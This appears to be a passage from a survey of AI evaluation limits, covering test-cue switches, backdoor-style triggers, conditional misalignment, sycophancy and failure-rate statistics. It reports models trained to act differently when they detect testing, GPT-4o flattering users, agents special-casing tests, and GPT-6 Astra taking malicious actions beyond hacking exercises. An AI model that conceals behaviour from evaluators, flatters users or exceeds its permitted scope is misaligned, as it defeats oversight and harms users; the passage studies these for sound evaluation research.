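$$1-\left(1-k^{-L}\right)^q \approx \frac{q}{k^L},$$

where the approximation holds as long as $q$ is much smaller than $k^L$.

If a fault is triggered by a secret sequence of six symbols, each drawn from a set of ten, there are a million possible sequences. A thousand random tests have a 0.1% chance of finding the fault, and a million have a 63% chance. Reaching 95% takes about three million tests. If the sequence has twelve symbols, a million tests have a one-in-a-million chance of finding the fault.

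The lock needs $L+1$ states: one for each number of correct inputs so far, from 0 to $L-1$, and one for when the attempt is over. That is $L$ more than the machine that always outputs 0. Any of the $k^L$ sequences could be the secret, and each attempt can open only one of the possible locks. A complete test that allows for $L$ extra states must therefore include at least $k^L$ attempts.

A developer can build something similar into a language model by training it to behave differently after a particular phrase. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $3 \times 10^{23}$ five-token phrases. Evaluators don't choose tokens at random, so their chance of trying a particular phrase is much higher than one in $3 \times 10^{23}$ if the phrase is common and much lower if it is meaningless.

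### Differences the evaluator cannot see

So far, any difference between two records has been enough to separate two models. But a person or a model has to grade the replies, and may be unable to tell some of them apart. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) builds a theory of evaluation on this limit.

The theory describes an evaluator by a partition, a division of all possible texts into cells. Two texts share a cell if the evaluator can't tell them apart. These texts are inputs and replies, so this is not a partition of models, although it limits which models the evaluator can separate. Write $P(x)$ for what the evaluator perceives in a text $x$, and $M(s)$ for the reply of model $M$ to input $s$. The evaluator can separate $M$ from $M'$ only by testing an input $s$ for which

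$$P(M(s)) \neq P(M'(s)).$$

A test suite can miss a difference between two models even on an input it contains, because the grader may give their different replies the same score. Harder questions won't help if the grader still can't distinguish the replies. A more sensitive grader could help, but only with differences that appear on questions in the suite.

Mahran illustrates this with twenty worked solutions, one with valid reasoning and one with flawed reasoning for each final answer from 0 to 9. A judge who reads only the final answer can't distinguish the two solutions that share an answer, and so groups the twenty into ten cells. In an "echo test", this judge sends a model one of the solutions and accepts any reply with the same final answer.

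- A careful model reads both the reasoning and the answer. It replies with a valid solution that has the same final answer, and passes all twenty times.
- An answer-only model ignores the reasoning. It gives exactly the same replies as the careful model and also passes all twenty times.
- A misreading model mistakes every 8 for a 3. It must reply to both in the same way, so it fails on at least one of them.

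A pass on all twenty texts shows only the minimum a model can distinguish. The model must be able to tell the ten final answers apart, or it would have failed on at least one text. It may also draw distinctions that the judge cannot detect, as the careful model does between valid and flawed reasoning.

One partition refines another if it separates everything that the other separates. The careful model's twenty cells refine the judge's ten. Often neither of two partitions refines the other. For example, a model might read the reasoning correctly but confuse 3 with 8, while the judge can tell 3 from 8 but misses differences in the reasoning. This model fails the echo test in the same place as the misreading model, so its failure doesn't show how well it reads reasoning.

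Several evaluators can separate more texts together than any of them can alone. The join of their partitions is the coarsest partition that refines each of them, so two texts share a cell of the join only if no evaluator can tell them apart. Suppose a second judge reads only the reasoning, which gives two cells. The join of the two judges has all twenty cells. The careful model can now demonstrate that it reads the reasoning by copying whether that reasoning is valid or flawed, while the answer-only model fails on all ten flawed solutions. An extra evaluator helps only if it separates two texts that all the others confuse, so a third judge who also reads only final answers would add nothing.

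This matters in practice when language models do the grading, since several copies of one judge may miss the same things. Mahran cites evidence that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. A panel of different judges is therefore likely to reveal more than a larger panel of similar ones.

The lower bound is less secure outside the example. It requires the judge to test every text, which is impossible with ordinary language, and it assumes a model always gives the same reply to the same input. Mahran shows that a model that confuses two texts but replies at random can pass on both with a probability of up to one quarter. Testing each text five times reduces this to less than 0.1%. The bound also applies to distinctions, not skill, since a program that just copies its input passes every echo test. Mahran extends the theory to models that deliberately conceal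 abilities or messages, where a pass also gives no information about what lies above the bound.

### Models that respond to signs of testing

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines what good behaviour in tests can establish about a model's alignment, meaning whether it follows the intended norms in every situation. The paper defines an indistinguishability set as all hypotheses about the model that predict the same test results with the same probabilities. This is the equivalence class under a suite, applied to whole conversations as well as single questions.

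The paper's theorem rests on three assumptions:

1. The evaluator observes only a finite set of interactions.
2. Models can respond to a cue that is correlated with being tested, such as the wording of a system prompt.
3. The possible models include two that behave identically in all the observed interactions but differently elsewhere.

The evaluator therefore cannot tell from the test which of these two models is present. The third assumption is nearly the same as this conclusion, and the proof would work without the cue. The theorem is correct, but on its own it adds little to Moore's result.

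A simulation in the paper shows more clearly why the cue matters. Software agents had to cross a grid with deadly lava tiles. Every test layout had visible guardrails, but only half of the deployment layouts did. One agent always avoided the lava, while the other did so only where it detected guardrails and otherwise took a risky shortcut. Across 100,000 test runs each, the cautious agent failed 0.009% of the time and the other 0.008%. In deployment, those rates were 0.024% and 48.381%. A few test layouts without guardrails would have revealed the difference between the agents, but running more tests with guardrails would not have.

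Santos-Grueiro also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model from Meta, to behave this way, using about 1,500 examples. The model had to output the label "refuse" if the system prompt announced an evaluation and "comply" if it announced deployment. On new user prompts with the original system prompts, it chose the intended label every time. An evaluator who used only the evaluation prompt would have gotten the same results from a model that always outputs "refuse".

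Rewording the system prompts without changing their meaning broke the switch.

| Reworded system prompt | "Refuse" | "Comply" | Neither label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announces an evaluation | 458 | 0 | 982 | 1,440 |
| Announces deployment | 501 | 1 | 938 | 1,440 |

The model chose the intended label in 459 of 2,880 cases, or 15.9%. Santos-Grueiro subtracts this from the original 100% and reports a "policy risk gap" of about 0.84. But the 15.9% combines both kinds of prompt, while the paper defines the gap for evaluation prompts. On those alone, the model was right in 458 of 1,440 cases, or 31.8%, which makes the gap about 0.68. The model also chose "refuse" slightly more often when told it was deployed. It seems to have learned to react to particular wordings rather than to detect testing in general.

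The experiment shows that such a model can exist and is easy to make. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one, because Santos-Grueiro trained the switch deliberately. A single test with the original deployment prompt would also have exposed the switch.

### Whether the result is trivial

It is largely fair to criticize Santos-Grueiro's theorem alone as obvious, since nobody expects a hundred questions to settle how a model will answer every other question. But Moore's construction is just as simple, and it was useful because it identified the obstacle as an unlimited number of states. Testers could then look for systems with a known limit on that number and construct complete tests for them. The impossibility results likewise show which assumptions evaluators need in order to draw a wider conclusion from a finite suite.

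Chow's method assumes bounded complexity, which can let a few tests identify a program completely. For example, if a credit-scoring program is known to compute a weighted sum of ten numbers plus a constant, its outputs for eleven well-chosen applicants determine its output for everyone. Santos-Grueiro accepts that a sufficiently restricted class of models, such as linear ones, could make identification possible again, but large language models are far outside such a class. An evaluator might still hope that training tends to produce simple behaviour rather than hidden switches. Santos-Grueiro replies that standard fine-tuning easily produced a switch. That result shows that training can produce a switch when the examples call for one, but not whether training tends to avoid switches when the examples don't.

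When a model's behaviour changes smoothly with its input, an evaluator can use test results to estimate how it will behave on similar inputs. Suppose an assistant recommends doses by body weight, and its error changes by at most 0.1 mg for each kilogram. Testing every ten kilograms from 40 to 120 takes nine tests. Any patient in that range is within five kilograms of a tested weight, so the error is at most 0.5 mg larger than at the nearest test. The number of tests grows quickly with the number of variables, and covering six variables at nine values each would take 531,441 tests.

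Smoothness is harder to assume for language because it is unclear which texts count as close. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the evaluation prompt without changing its meaning, the share of intended labels fell from 100% to 31.8%. That model had unusual training, so the size of the drop may not be typical, but evaluators still can't take smoothness for granted.

The remaining assumption is that the model does not behave differently because it is being tested. Here Santos-Grueiro has a more informative result than the main theorem. Let $R$ record whether the model is in a test or in real use, with equal probability, and let $Z$ be everything the model can observe. The mutual information $I(Z;R)$ measures how much those observations reveal about which of the two it is. If $V$ is the largest difference between testing and use in the probability of any set of replies, then

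$$V \leq \sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)}.$$

If the observations reveal nothing, $V$ is zero and the model's replies have the same distribution in both settings. If they reveal 0.005 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits), the probability of a harmful reply can differ by at most 10 percentage points. Above 0.5 nats, the bound is greater than 1 and rules nothing out. A test that the model can recognise with certainty reveals about 0.69 nats.

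Meeting this condition takes more than removing the word "evaluation" from the prompt. $Z$ includes the user's question, so a suite of exam problems reveals a great deal about whether the model is being tested if real users rarely ask such problems. The information is zero only if the evaluator draws the test inputs from the same distribution as real use and presents them in the same way.

Random sampling of this kind supports conclusions about untested questions even without assuming limited complexity or smoothness. If a model answers $q$ randomly drawn questions without failing, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about $3/q$ of such questions. For 1,000 questions, that limit is 0.3%. A service that answers a million questions a day could stay within the limit and still fail almost 3,000 times a day, and all of those failures could be on the same dangerous subject.

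## Which inputs are tested, and differences that appear only elsewhere

Developers usually write or collect test questions about the abilities and harms they already have in mind, rather than drawing them at random from real use. A model can therefore change a great deal in other kinds of conversation without any effect on its test results. This happened with a ChatGPT update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

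### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, with a noticeably more sycophantic version, one that tried too hard to please the user. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI treats this as a safety problem because many people ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

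The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One change, to reinforcement learning, added a rating based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In this stage of training, software rates the model's replies and adjusts the weights to make highly rated replies more likely. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main rating signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

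Before the release, OpenAI ran four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed question sets on maths, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |
| Hands-on testing | Experts talking freely with the model | Some said it felt slightly off |
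| A/B test | A small group of real users, with their ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of the evaluations in the release process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made them part of that process. The company gave more weight to good numbers than to the impressions of a few testers. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. Engineers changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

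Missing inputs explain only part of this failure. OpenAI concluded that its offline evaluations were not broad or deep enough to catch the behaviour. But the A/B test ran on real conversations, so it probably included the kind in which the model flattered people. OpenAI measured approval in that test, and people who enjoy flattery give it a thumbs-up. Training had also pushed the model towards earning the same kind of rating, so a good A/B result was weak evidence that the update was good for users. The expert testers could choose their own inputs and report anything that bothered them, which may be why they noticed something.

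OpenAI then added sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to treat behaviour problems, including those of personality and reliability, as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B test results are good.

OpenAI did publish measurements for a later release. *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives sycophancy scores on a fixed set of messages that resemble real traffic, where lower is better. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, and the two main GPT-5 models scored 0.052 (64% lower) and 0.040. In early tests on live traffic, the model that scored 0.052 gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, which could have taught the model to do well only on messages like those in the test. The live results make this less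 likely, although they can't rule out a flaw in how OpenAI grades sycophancy.

Fixed messages can still miss problems that develop over a long exchange. OpenAI therefore also tested GPT-6 Astra with simulated users, whose messages depend on what the model has just written (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). These tests looked for emotional reliance and for poor handling of mental health and self-harm. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all three.

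### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a general reason why good test results can hide such differences. Developers usually test a model on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but isn't used in training. A training process is underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on this test. Arbitrary details of training then determine which of these models the developer gets. One such detail is the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples.

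Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, give the example of a program that labels photographs. If the birds in its training photos appear in nature and the cars appear in cities, the program can learn to recognise either the object or the background. Both strategies score well on more photos of the same kind, but a program that relies on the background would mislabel a bird in a street. Teney and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, held-out accuracy can't identify which model is better on unfamiliar photos.

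D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecified training, in which retrained models fail in different ways, from training on misleading data. Misleading data led one skin cancer classifier to rely on the ink that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. Any model that scores as well as possible on such images will use the ink, so retraining won't help. To look for variation from underspecification, the researchers retrained models with only arbitrary changes, such as a new seed, and gave them stress tests, which probe particular behaviours with specially designed inputs. They found it in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

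The clearest example with language is from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), in which McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times on the same data. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting weights of the small final layer that chooses the label.

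On 9,815 held-out items, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then used a stress test in which the second sentence reuses the words of the first. In one part, the second sentence swaps the subject and object. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these items ranged from 0.0%, for a model that treated every such pair as an implication, to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

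On average, a pair of models gave different labels on 6.9% of the held-out items, or about 680 items. An evaluator who had kept each model's labels would have known that the models differed, but would have needed the stress test to find out how much they differed on word order.

Later results on large language models are mixed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found that the seed used in fine-tuning significantly affects both scores and answers to individual items. Its example is two models that both score 60% but agree on only 20% of items. That is the lowest agreement possible at those scores, so the example is better read as an illustration than as a typical pair. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained small language models from scratch with ten seeds for each of five sizes, and some of the fifty runs were outliers.

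Differences between training runs may shrink as models get larger. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. Larger models became more alike again late in training, while the smallest never did. The models also agreed less reliably on rare tokens than on common ones. If these results hold for today's much larger models, the remaining differences between runs will tend to be in unusual material, which a general benchmark suite contains little of.

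### Conditional misalignment

Fine-tuning can also create a large difference that only certain prompts reveal. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment. Others proposed to remove it with benign examples, either mixed into the harmful data or added in a second round of training.

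Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether these cures work. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. In a separate experiment, they mixed the two kinds of data from the start. They asked each model eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck. They collected 100 answers to each question without a system prompt and another 100 with a system prompt that told the model to write its answer as a Python string, which made the questions look a little like the insecure-code examples.

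| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, no system prompt | Misaligned answers, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, then 10,000 benign examples | GPT-4o | 0.1% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 benign examples | GPT-4.1 | None | "Substantial" |
| Mix with 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mix with 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Mix with 90% insecure code | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
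| Mix with 90% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The evidence from the mixtures is much stronger than the GPT-4o result in the first row. That result, 0.41%, is about ten answers out of 2,400 (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three training runs), and two of the questions accounted for most of the effect. The paper describes the rate as ten times higher than without the prompt, but the percentages it gives differ only by a factor of four. Still, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers before fine-tuning, so the second round of training had not fully restored it.

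In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, and its score on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthfulness, matched the original model's. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. When the question about making a quick buck mentioned the maritime industry, 4.3% were misaligned.

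These results bear on whether models learn hidden switches without deliberate training. Santos-Grueiro's training examples called for different labels under different system prompts. Dubiński and colleagues included no examples of misaligned answers to personal questions, yet their models learned to give such answers, but only in some contexts. This was possible because the harmful examples in their data all involved code or fish. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes a model's tendencies both in general and in particular contexts, and that benign data mainly corrects the general ones.

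The same paper contains a close parallel to the 100 BERT models. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 ten times, with different seeds, on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography. During training, they added a system prompt about adopting an unexpected character, intending the model to show the persona only under that prompt. Without any system prompt, seven of the ten models gave their name as Hitler in at most 1% of replies. Under the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from 0% to 90% across models. The persona appeared at a substantial rate even under a prompt that told the models never to adopt unexpected characters.

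The researchers acknowledge that all of these experiments used small-scale fine-tuning on artificial data. They also chose the test prompts with full knowledge of the training data, which an outside evaluator would not have. But they cite a case from more realistic training, in which MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and had become more broadly misaligned. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model worked as an agent.

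### Context confusion

Fine-tuning can cause this kind of damage without harmful examples. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models, each with 3 to 8 billion weights, on advice that was appropriate in its own setting. One dataset covered choosing animals by sex in farming and breeding. Another contained advice encouraging researchers to keep and share their data. A third gave factual descriptions of dangerous acts, such as animals jumping from cliffs. Each dataset had about 1,000 examples.

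The researchers then asked the models about gender equality, app users' privacy and people's physical safety, where the same behaviour would be wrong. A language model judged the replies. Across the four models, the share of misaligned replies rose after fine-tuning from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1% on gender equality, and from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2% on privacy. The increase was smaller for physical safety, where the two Llama models had already done badly before fine-tuning.

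The results for one of them, Llama-3-8B, show how narrow the damage was. The last three rows are broader tests of alignment.

| Misaligned replies on | Before | After animal-breeding data | After data-sharing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 3.4% | 51.1% | 3.4% |
| Privacy | 2.2% | 7.6% | 28.2% |
| Physical safety | 20.9% | 11.7% | 10.4% |
| Emergent misalignment questions | 0.2% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
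| XSTest, safe questions | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| WildJailbreak, benign questions | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.8% |

An evaluator who ran only the broader tests after the animal-breeding training would have seen misalignment rise by at most 1.6 percentage points, although half the model's replies about gender equality had become misaligned. The model even appeared to have improved on physical safety. The broader tests did show some change after training on the descriptions of dangerous acts. Three of the four models then gave about 13 misaligned replies to the 210 WildJailbreak questions, up from five to seven.

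The high rates do not predict how often ordinary users would see such replies, because the researchers wrote each test question as a counterpart to a training example and then made the questions more challenging. Rewording the questions lowered the rates but left them well above where they had started. The effect also appeared with existing data. Bakman and colleagues picked out 391 examples from Dolly, a public fine-tuning dataset, that involve choosing among several options, such as which vehicles to avoid if you don't want to risk a flat tire. Models trained on these gave more misaligned answers about which group of job applicants to avoid than models trained on 391 random Dolly examples.

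Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably reduce the privacy problem, but 50 good examples about users' privacy brought the rate back to its original level. A developer who knows which subject is affected can therefore test for the damage and repair it with few examples, but the training data contained no misaligned examples that would have identified the subject.

### What zero failures can show

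The limit of about $3/n$ on the failure rate after $n$ tests without a failure is known as the rule of three. It comes from a short calculation. Suppose the model fails on a proportion $p$ of inputs and the evaluator draws $n$ inputs independently. The probability of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

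If the true rate were higher than this, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

For $n = 1{,}000$, the exact limit is 0.299%, which gives the earlier figure of almost 3,000 failures in a million questions. If a million people each ask ten questions a day and failures are independent, the test result is consistent with up to about 29,500 people a day getting at least one bad answer. To lower the limit to one failure per million questions, the evaluator would need about three million tests without a failure.

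The calculation applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. After its benign training, GPT-4.1 gave no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions. With 100 answers to each question, the 95% upper limit on the rate of misaligned answers is 0.37%. This limit is valid for those eight questions without a system prompt. It does not apply to the failure rate with the coding prompt, and collecting more answers to the same eight questions would not change that.

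Tests of GPT-6 Astra show a similar contrast. OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol very hard hacking exercises, with a tempting shortcut planted outside the assigned target. Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI cautions that this does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings. The UK AI Security Institute also gave Astra difficult hacking exercises, in which the simulated internet seemed to have been left open by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the exercise with malicious actions, such as trying to slip harmful code into other people's software projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so the institute does not know how far these figures apply to real systems.

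### How far wider testing helps

Evaluators can respond by varying the context of their questions and using software to search for failures. If many prompts can trigger the behaviour, they do not have to guess a secret sequence, as they would with the combination lock. For the models trained on insecure code, several other coding contexts also triggered it, including a note that the user was a professional Python programmer.

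Testing in a well-chosen context can make failures much easier to find. Suppose that one conversation in a thousand involves a coding template, and that the model misbehaves in 40% of those and never elsewhere. At a million conversations a day, it would misbehave in about 400. A random sample of a thousand real conversations would have a 67% chance of containing no failures, while ten tests with the template would have a 99.4% chance of finding at least one.

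But some triggers are narrow. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 with a different system prompt, about answering as a well-known 20th-century person might, the model gave its name as Hitler 90% of the time under that exact prompt. Removing either "well-known" or "20th-century" eliminated the behaviour. The researchers doubt that evaluators could guess such cues without knowing the training data, or try every possibility. They point to SURF, a tool by Murray and colleagues that uses the structure of the training data to look for unintended behaviour.

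Developers with many users can also draw varied contexts from real conversations. OpenAI takes recent conversations and replaces the old model's reply with one written by the new model. Software then searches the new replies for unwanted behaviour and estimates how common each kind will be after release. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the company tried this on four GPT-5-series models with about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before they could see any data from real use.

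*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports how well replayed conversations predicted which kinds of behaviour would become more or less frequent after GPT-5.4's release. Among those whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts were right about the direction 92% of the time. Forecasts from deliberately difficult prompts were right 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. This is good evidence that realistic inputs reveal changes that difficult prompts miss. Before a release, however, nobody knows which behaviours will change that much, so developers can't assume that any particular forecast is 92% reliable.

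Replaying conversations might not have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o. The inputs would have been suitable, but someone would still have had to check the replies for sycophancy or notice it as a new kind of failure.

The method is hardest to apply to agents, because their behaviour depends on files, tools and services that the replay has to imitate. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 programming tasks from its staff, with another model simulating the tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra received more flags for searching for passwords and other credentials. When a judge was shown a real run and a simulated Astra run and had to pick the real one, it chose the simulated run 42.6% of the time; random guessing would give 50%. Neither model received a flag in the most severe category, which covers actions that form part of a broader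 misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate of such flags is about one in 18,000 tasks, provided the tasks resemble those of OpenAI's staff.

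## How answers are scored and averaged, and what cancels out

An evaluator who has chosen suitable inputs and recorded every output can still lose a difference in the next two steps, marking and averaging.

### Different outputs with the same mark

Right-or-wrong marking gives zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", although a wrong answer can do more harm. The AA-Omniscience test, from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models guess on questions they cannot answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

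If a model answers a share $a$ of all questions correctly and guesses on a share $h$ of the rest, it gives wrong answers to a share $(1-a)h$ of all questions. Suppose two models each answer 500 of 1,000 questions correctly, but one has a guessing rate of 59% and the other 4%. The first gives 295 wrong answers and the second gives 20, so the guessing rate separates two models that have the same accuracy. It can't replace accuracy, though, because the number of wrong answers depends on both. A model with 95% accuracy and a guessing rate of 59% gives about 30 wrong answers in 1,000, and so does a model with 20% accuracy and a guessing rate of 4%.

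Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, often get a single mark for the outcome. *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) gives invented examples of agents that reach the same outcome in different ways. Two negotiators win the same discount for a client, one by persuasion and the other by threats. Two programming agents make code pass all its tests, but one repairs the fault while the other writes special cases for the tested inputs. Two customer service agents both earn a "satisfied" rating, one by working through the complaint and the other by offering a refund straight away.

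Let $M$ be the score and $\phi$ the property the evaluator cares about, such as honesty in negotiation. The score does not identify the property if there are two agents $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ for which

$$M(\pi_1) = M(\pi_2) \quad\text{but}\quad \phi(\pi_1) \neq \phi(\pi_2).$$

The evaluator then needs another measurement that differs whenever $\phi$ does. In the programming example, more tests of the same kind would be enough, because the special cases would fail on new inputs. In the negotiation example, scoring more negotiations by the size of the discount would never reveal the threats, so someone has to read the messages. For the customer service agents, Cherep and colleagues suggest simulating complaints of varying difficulty and measuring the length of each conversation, which would not vary for an agent that pays everyone immediately.

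They also cite real cases from robotics. Seyde and colleagues (2021) restricted a controller to two settings, full on and full off. It matched conventional controllers on standard benchmarks, although moving this way can damage a physical machine.

### Marking related questions together

Some properties appear only when an evaluator compares a model's answers to related questions. In *Beyond Local Accuracy*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied logic questions whose answer is "true", "false" or "unknown". For each question, they added one edited version that changed the correct answer and another that kept it the same.

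Before testing any real model, the researchers defined seven simple strategies. One reasons properly, another never changes its answer, and a third changes its answer after any edit to the question. All seven give the same answer to the original question, so a benchmark of original questions can't tell them apart. The two edited versions together split them into three groups. To separate all seven, the researchers also had to vary how the model gives its answer and which letter stands for which answer, which makes 36 observations per question. Separating only the proper reasoner from the other six takes two well-chosen observations, one on each edited version. That number depends on the list of strategies, and a longer list might require more.

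The researchers then tested two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models answered 62.0% of the original questions correctly, but answered all three versions of a question correctly only 32.4% of the time. Much of this gap could arise simply because three correct answers are less likely than one. A model with an independent 62% chance on each version would get any given two versions both right only 38% of the time, and all three less often.

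The initial experiment's results are more informative. When the models had answered the original correctly, they kept their answer after 92% of the edits that should have made no difference. They switched correctly after only 17% of the edits that made the answer "unknown". They may have overlooked the edits or may just rarely answer "unknown".

### What a model can score without looking

An evaluator also needs to know what a model could score without using the input. If there are two equally common answers, that score is 50%. The score is less obvious when the answer is a measurement, because a plausible guess may be close enough to the true value to count as correct.

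In *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026) showed models videos of a droplet falling past a ruler. The models had to report the droplet's speed and the distance between the ruler's marks. In some videos, the researchers relabelled the ruler to halve or double this distance and left everything else unchanged. The three conditions (original, halved and doubled) were equally common, so a model that ignores the ruler and always reports the same distance can be right at most one third of the time, which is the blind baseline. In general, the blind baseline equals the share of the most common condition, as long as no answer counts as correct under two conditions and nothing else in the input reveals the condition.

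Two of the three models got none of 243 answers right, and the third got one of 240. They mostly reported 0.5 or 1 mm, while the true distance on the original ruler was about 1.59 mm. The researchers then told each model to ignore the video and report fixed values, including the correct distance for the original ruler. Every model then scored 27 out of 81, or one third. Since these instructions raised the scores, a higher score on this test does not by itself show that a model is measuring anything.

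Changing only the ruler leaves another ambiguity. The table shows how three kinds of model would change the speed they report.

| How the model gets its answer | Ruler relabelled to double the distance | Whole picture enlarged to double size |
|---|---|---|
| Measures the droplet against the ruler | Doubles | Stays the same |
| Tracks the droplet but ignores the ruler | Stays the same | Doubles |
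| Always reports the same speed | Stays the same | Stays the same |

An evaluator cannot separate the last two models by relabelling the ruler, however extreme the new label is, or the first from the last by enlarging the picture. Making both changes can separate all three. Khanbayov and colleagues prove that, for models whose answer is a product of powers of their inputs, an evaluator needs at least $n$ independent kinds of change to check the use of $n$ inputs.

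One of the real models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, behaved much like the last row, reporting a speed of 1.5 metres per second in 214 of 243 cases. The 27 clips all came from one laboratory setup, so they are weak evidence of how these models measure other things, but the baseline arithmetic applies to any test of this form.

### How gains and losses cancel

Even with perfect marking, averaging can hide a difference between models, and adding a question can make two different scores equal. Suppose models C and D take a four-question test, and the evaluator then adds a fifth question.

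| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Score on four | Q5 | Score on five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% | 0 | 60% |
| Model D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 1 | 60% |

The records now differ on two questions instead of one, but the scores are the same. When all questions count equally, D's success on Q5 fully offsets its failure on Q3. If Q3 counted double because it was about a medicine dose, C would score 67% and D 50%.

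A flip is an item whose result changes between correct and incorrect when one model replaces another. Let $g$ be the share of items that the new model gains and $l$ the share that it loses. The change in accuracy is their difference, and the flip rate is their sum:

$$\Delta = g - l, \qquad F = g + l.$$

An evaluator who reports both $F$ and $\Delta$ lets readers recover the gains and losses, since $g = (F+\Delta)/2$ and $l = (F-\Delta)/2$. In *The Vulnerability Window* (2026), a quantized reward model (a model that rates other models' replies) changed 2.68% of its choices between two replies, while its accuracy fell by 0.34 percentage points. So about 1.51% of its choices became wrong and 1.17% became right. The fall in accuracy, taken by itself, was small enough to be due to chance.

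Researchers updating models were already counting "negative flips", answers that changed from correct to incorrect. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) counted flips in both directions after compression. They compared six ways of quantizing language models on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by at most about 2%, but up to 13.6% of items flipped. One 8-bit method produced almost no flips. When they removed a model's final layers one by one, the flip rate climbed steadily while accuracy barely changed.

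The flip rate does not count changes from one wrong answer to another. Dutta and colleagues left these out partly because users may care less about them. Including them would have raised the rate by 43% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark.

### Correctness agreement and kappa

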